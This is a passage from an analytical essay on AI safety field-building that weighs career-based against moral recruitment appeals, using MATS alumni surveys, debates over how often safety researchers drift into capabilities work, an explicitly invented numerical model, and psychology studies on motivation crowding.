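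If newcomers can be useful that quickly, organisers who expect very powerful AI soon would do better to offer students something useful to do next summer than to promise them a career, and could admit that nobody knows what the jobs will look like after that. It is strange to tell a first-year student that AI could transform the world within three years and also that a good job will be waiting after graduation.

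## Whether people who came for a career keep working on safety

A student who finds a good job in AI safety may later leave it for a better one. Someone who has learned to train language models and run experiments on them can do much the same work for a team that wants to make the models more powerful. Supporters of moral framing expect people who came for a career to make this move more often than people who came because they cared about safety. That seems likely, but nobody has measured the difference. How much it matters also depends on how much harm each departure does.

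### Research first or readings first

Joshua Clymer proposed opening with research projects. An organiser of Oxford's group replied that her group required a round of introductory readings first, because so many machine-learning students want research experience that a group offering it straight away might fill up with people mainly interested in capabilities. The group would then be using its own mentors and money to make them better at capabilities work.

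Clymer thought this was a good point and suggested another way to filter. Students would take a research training programme, reading papers and writing code, and organisers would consider how much each student seemed to care about safety before letting them into the research. The training would have to be real, because renaming the discussion course would mislead people. He thought it would "probably be pretty easy" to tell who cared. He also hoped that talking about AI risk at socials and inviting safety researchers to dinner would change students' attitudes, and might be the main way they came to care about safety.

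In 2023, MATS treated its advertising and its admission test as separate tools. It had mostly advertised by word of mouth and on job boards and forums that people in AI safety already read, but that summer it also tried Twitter, YouTube and TikTok. It still asked applicants demanding questions about AI safety, and it paid much less than its typical fellow could have earned as an industry intern. MATS described these as barriers to entry, meant to make the programme less attractive than similar ones in industry.

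Clymer was probably too confident that organisers could tell who cared about safety, because students who want a research place can learn what to say from the readings. Ryan Kidd argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field can advertise widely because selective programmes can keep their standards high. A reader replied that the people the field wants to filter out would come to see the selectors as opponents, which would make almost every sign of talent harder to trust.

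Accepting low pay is a sign of commitment that is harder to fake than enthusiasm. In a 2024 MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. But even someone who cares only about money might do an unpaid fellowship if it leads to a very well-paid job.

Selectors also have to use what they learn about applicants' motivation. In summer 2026, MATS still asked applicants about their motivation but did not score it separately on the largest track, though mentors could consider it later.

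### Where pay and status lead

*Monetary and social incentives in longtermist careers* was written by someone who ran career support for people entering fields such as AI safety. The author worried that money and status were drawing people in before they had thought carefully. Early-career jobs in these fields sometimes paid within 30% of a comparable job in business, and offered access to well-known people and exclusive offices. Student organisers also drew members in, because the organisers' own career choices made these careers seem more real.

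A commenter pointed out that similar incentives affect people who have already joined:

| People are drawn towards | And away from | Because of |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on AI | Theory | Pay, location and job security |
| Organisations that give grants | Organisations that live on them | Job security |
| Companies building more powerful AI | Organisations outside them | Pay |
| AI | Other risks | Pay and a fashionable subject |

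With incentives like these, a person can gradually leave safety work without ever deciding to give it up. They might move from theory to experiments, then to a company's safety team, then to a team that trains the company's models, gaining a little more money or security each time. Another reader found the pull of the companies the most frightening item on the list and wanted to know how many safety researchers who joined them had later switched to capabilities work. Nobody in the discussion had a figure.

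Safety organisations can't keep people by paying more. 80,000 Hours notes that AI companies can offer people millions of dollars to speed up AI progress, and concludes that the safety field will have to compete through compelling arguments and ideas. This favours moral or risk framing, at least for keeping people.

Some critics think training programmes make the problem worse by preparing people for prestigious jobs at AI companies. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* considered programmes good if they put people in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening, and bad if they send people to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power. By this standard, a fellowship could do harm even if all its alumni joined a company's safety team and none left the field.

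Safety research can also help make AI more powerful. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, may show engineers where a model is inefficient. Researchers used interpretability benchmarks to evaluate ideas for Hyena, a more efficient language-model architecture. Someone could therefore keep a safety job for 20 years and also contribute a good deal to AI capabilities.

Geoffrey Irving thinks many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments or non-profits, even if they would keep working on safety where they are. Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, said this in a 2026 interview, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*. His main argument is that the companies already have many safety researchers, so one more adds less there than elsewhere. He suspects that researchers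 overlook this because each thinks their own project is irreplaceable, when the company would probably cover some of it after they left. At the institute, he found that other governments paid more attention to research by independent evaluators such as METR when it came to them from a fellow government.

Irving agrees that it would probably be bad if everyone left the companies at once. He also has a stake in the question, since he co-founded Resolution, a non-profit research organisation that needs staff. But career framing gives people little reason to choose a government job over a better-paid one at a company, and if he is right, this is a problem that retention figures would not show.

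The same may be true of people who could run organisations. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 literature review, found that the evidence of employers struggling to find leaders and founders was still only anecdotal, though its author thought the field probably needed more of them.

### Where alumni work now

MATS has published the most about what happens to its alumni. In the 2024 survey, 72 people from its first four programmes replied, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in AI alignment or in controlling AI systems, and another 29% were doing independent alignment research. One person (1.4%) reported working on capabilities. MATS generally counted people on AI companies' safety teams as working on alignment.

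Two more alumni who worked on capabilities replied too late to be included in the statistics. All three briefly described their jobs to MATS. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its abilities, though one of them also worked on alignment. The third was involved with start-ups meant to improve AI safety, which most people wouldn't call capabilities work.

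Five months after an extension programme for 36 fellows in 2024, MATS found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work.

In the 2026 comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one commenter used the 2024 survey to calculate that three MATS alumni went into capabilities for every 100 employed in safety. Someone from MATS then gave a higher figure from its career data, which showed one alumnus in capabilities for every eight in safety, or more than 12 per 100. Perhaps more alumni had switched by 2026, or perhaps those who had gone into capabilities were less likely to answer a survey from a safety programme.

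According to a rough count, about 30 of 647 alumni (4.5%) of nine fellowships, including MATS, were working at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. The count relied partly on AI tools, and on one person's judgement of which jobs were safety work.

Judging by these numbers, most people who complete a good fellowship don't go into capabilities. But we can learn little from them about people who came for a career, because they aren't broken down by why alumni joined. The 2024 survey covers the years when MATS was advertising mainly to people already concerned about AI and trying to keep others out. An undergraduate who joined a campus group to find a mentor might behave quite differently.

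In *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, Jeyapragasan preferred AI safety groups to effective altruism groups, but allowed that strong ethical commitments might matter more for long-term career changes than he had estimated. One reader thought effective altruism was good at keeping people for the long term and said somebody must have quantified this, but did not give a figure.

Many people also leave because they can't find safety work. One respondent to the MATS survey had been applying for safety jobs for years, found living on short-term grants too stressful, and had begun to doubt that continuing would do much good. Readers of Jeyapragasan's essay knew people who couldn't or wouldn't find safety jobs and had gone into capabilities work instead. One reader had heard MATS fellows joke that they would have to do the same.

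Someone in this position may have been recruited by a moral appeal, but they need a job more than another reason to care. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* proposed a kind of insurance for promising people who try field-building. If they failed and couldn't find another decent job, a funder would pay them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years. The commenter expected the funder to pay out very little, since most would find work within months.

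### How much harm can a departure do?

Suppose a moral appeal brings a group 20 recruits and a career appeal brings it 60. These numbers are invented, as are the ones for what the recruits do later:

| | Moral appeal | Career appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits | 20 | 60 |
| Stay in safety | 16 | 24 |
| Go into capabilities | 4 | 36 |

The career appeal produces half as many safety workers again, but nine times as many capabilities workers. To compare the two, let each safety worker do one unit of good and each departure to capabilities do *h* units of harm. Assume for now that none of these people would have worked on AI otherwise. The career appeal is better if

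*24 − 36h > 16 − 4h*

which means that *h* must be less than one quarter. A departure has to do less than a quarter as much harm as a safety worker does good.

| Harm done by one departure (*h*) | Net good, moral appeal | Net good, career appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16.0 | 23.6 |
| 0.1 | 15.6 | 20.4 |
| 0.2 | 15.2 | 16.8 |
| 0.25 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 12.0 | −12.0 |

People who run these programmes mostly think *h* is small. In 2023 MATS guessed that one more safety researcher would make up for five to ten more capabilities researchers, which puts *h* between 0.1 and 0.2. In *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, Jeyapragasan guessed that recruiting could be beneficial even if it produced more than ten capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, which puts *h* below 0.1. The person from MATS who reported the eight-to-one ratio had come to think *h* was closer to 0.01, though 0.1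 wasn't crazy.

The career appeal comes out ahead under all these guesses. But the guesses come from people whose work looks better if *h* is small, and some of the reasoning is weak. For example, MATS argued in 2023 that most capabilities researchers did pointless things such as image generation, which hardly applies to alumni who join a leading company's pretraining team.

Another argument for a small *h* is based on the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* imagined a world with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a programme adds 500 people to each group, the ratio falls from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1, which the commenter considered much better. But capabilities research would also have 5% more people, so dangerous systems might arrive sooner. The same reasoning would also favour a programme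 that sent nine people into capabilities for every one it sent into safety, because that would improve the ratio slightly, yet few people would want to fund such a programme.

The hypothetical recruits may leave safety work more often than real ones would. Jeyapragasan's best guess was that AI safety groups produced one capabilities researcher for every 20 safety researchers, though he said he didn't really trust his numbers. Two readers suspected that the true proportion of capabilities researchers was higher, and one of them pointed out that most of a student group's effects appear years later. Even so, if people who came for a career stayed in safety at anything like the rate MATS reports for its alumni, the larger group of recruits would easily be worth having.

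An accurate admission test could also help. Suppose organisers test only the career recruits, and admit 20 of the 24 who would stay and 18 of the 36 who would leave. This keeps out half of the future capabilities researchers, but the career appeal still does better only if *h* is below 0.29, because the test also rejects four people who would have stayed. If organisers admitted the same 20 but only 9 of the 36, the career appeal would do better at any *h* below 0.8. Clymer's plan therefore depends heavily on whether organisers can tell who cares.

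Some of the people who leave would have worked on capabilities anyway. Jeyapragasan thought student groups rarely got people interested in AI who weren't interested already. According to MATS, only 10% of its fellows were undergraduates in 2023 and most would probably have ended up in AI regardless. Suppose 30 of the 60 career recruits would have gone into capabilities without the group, and so would 5 of the 20 moral recruits. The career appeal then adds only 6 people to capabilities, while the moral appeal removes one. The career appeal is better if

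*24 − 6h > 16 + h*

or *h* is less than about 1.14. A departure could then do slightly more harm than a safety worker does good, and the career appeal would still come out ahead.

This adjustment favours the career appeal because it leaves out the Oxford organiser's worry that people who were always going to work on capabilities may do it sooner or better after the group has trained them. It also doesn't allow for the fact that some of the recruits who stay would have gone into safety without any group. This is probably more common among those who already cared, so leaving it out makes the career appeal look worse by comparison.

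### Leaving out of conviction

The example also assumes that people with moral motives are less likely to go into capabilities, which the history of the leading AI companies gives some reason to doubt. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely speaking, founded as a result of recruiting people to work on existential risk. The commenter thought that if these companies are counted, such recruiting has probably done more harm than good so far.

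Others replied that anyone who blames recruiters for the companies should also credit them with the wider movement to prevent catastrophe. One thought that without that movement, the world would be facing the same risks with less understanding and less time to prepare. Nobody can know how the past 15 years would have gone without it. But founders of all three companies had spoken publicly about the dangers of advanced AI, and people can decide to build a dangerous technology because they think somebody more careless will build it otherwise. Someone who only wants a pleasant, well-paid job is unlikely to found a company for that reason.

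Founders can also make an average value of *h* misleading. If one recruit in a thousand starts a company that speeds up the whole industry, that person could do more harm than all the others who join capabilities teams.

People who join a company for moral reasons may find that their colleagues are unusually hopeful. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving recalls that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, were already disagreeing at OpenAI in about 2018 over whether a model trained to behave well would keep behaving well as it became more powerful, with Amodei the more optimistic. Irving suggests there may be an "evaporative cooling effect", in which doubters leave and optimists stay. A company's staff could then become more confident without anybody changing their mind, and new recruits would hear fewer doubts each year.

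### Can a career appeal weaken a moral motive?

Career appeals might attract the wrong people, and they might also reduce the motivation of students who already care about safety. Psychologists and economists call it motivation crowding when a reward weakens a person's own reasons for doing something.

In a 1973 experiment, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied nursery-school children who liked drawing. They promised some of the children a certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, the children who had been promised the certificate spent about half as much of their free time drawing as the others. The surprise certificate had no such effect, so the promise seems to have reduced the children's interest. In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments on rewards and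 found that expecting a tangible reward tended to reduce people's later interest in a task, while praise tended to increase it. Other psychologists have disputed how general the effect is.

A recruitment poster that mentions careers may be less likely to weaken motivation than the certificates were, because the reward it promises is vague and distant, and students already know that people get paid for working. The children also enjoyed drawing before they were offered certificates, whereas many students haven't yet thought about AI safety and so have no existing motivation to weaken. In Zambia, the health workers who responded to the career poster did more work than the others.

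Amy Wrzesniewski, Barry Schwartz and colleagues looked more directly at who stays in a 2014 study of more than 10,000 cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Cadets who came for reasons internal to military service were more likely to become officers and to serve beyond the required period. But this advantage was smaller among those who also had strong instrumental reasons, such as getting a better job later.

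If the same is true of AI safety, a student who cares about the risk and also wants a prestigious career may be less likely to stay than one who cares only about the risk. However, the researchers measured the motives cadets already had rather than assigning them, so the cadets with mixed motives may have differed in other ways. The study also didn't test advertisements, and one line about jobs on a poster probably doesn't make a student who is worried about the risk start caring mainly about a career.

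Crowding out seems more likely after students have joined, if organisers keep talking about placements and admire whoever gets the most impressive offer. Money can also affect people's opinions. *Monetary and social incentives in longtermist careers* quotes William MacAskill's warning that people are "incentivised to believe whatever will help them get funding". A researcher whose next grant depends on a particular theory of AI risk may work as hard as ever but become less willing to notice that the theory is wrong.

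People's experiences after joining can also strengthen or weaken their commitment. One respondent to the MATS survey had found independent research gruelling and lonely, and said that without the programme's caring community they probably wouldn't be as committed to a career in AI safety. Another left feeling they had no place in that community, and became less involved.
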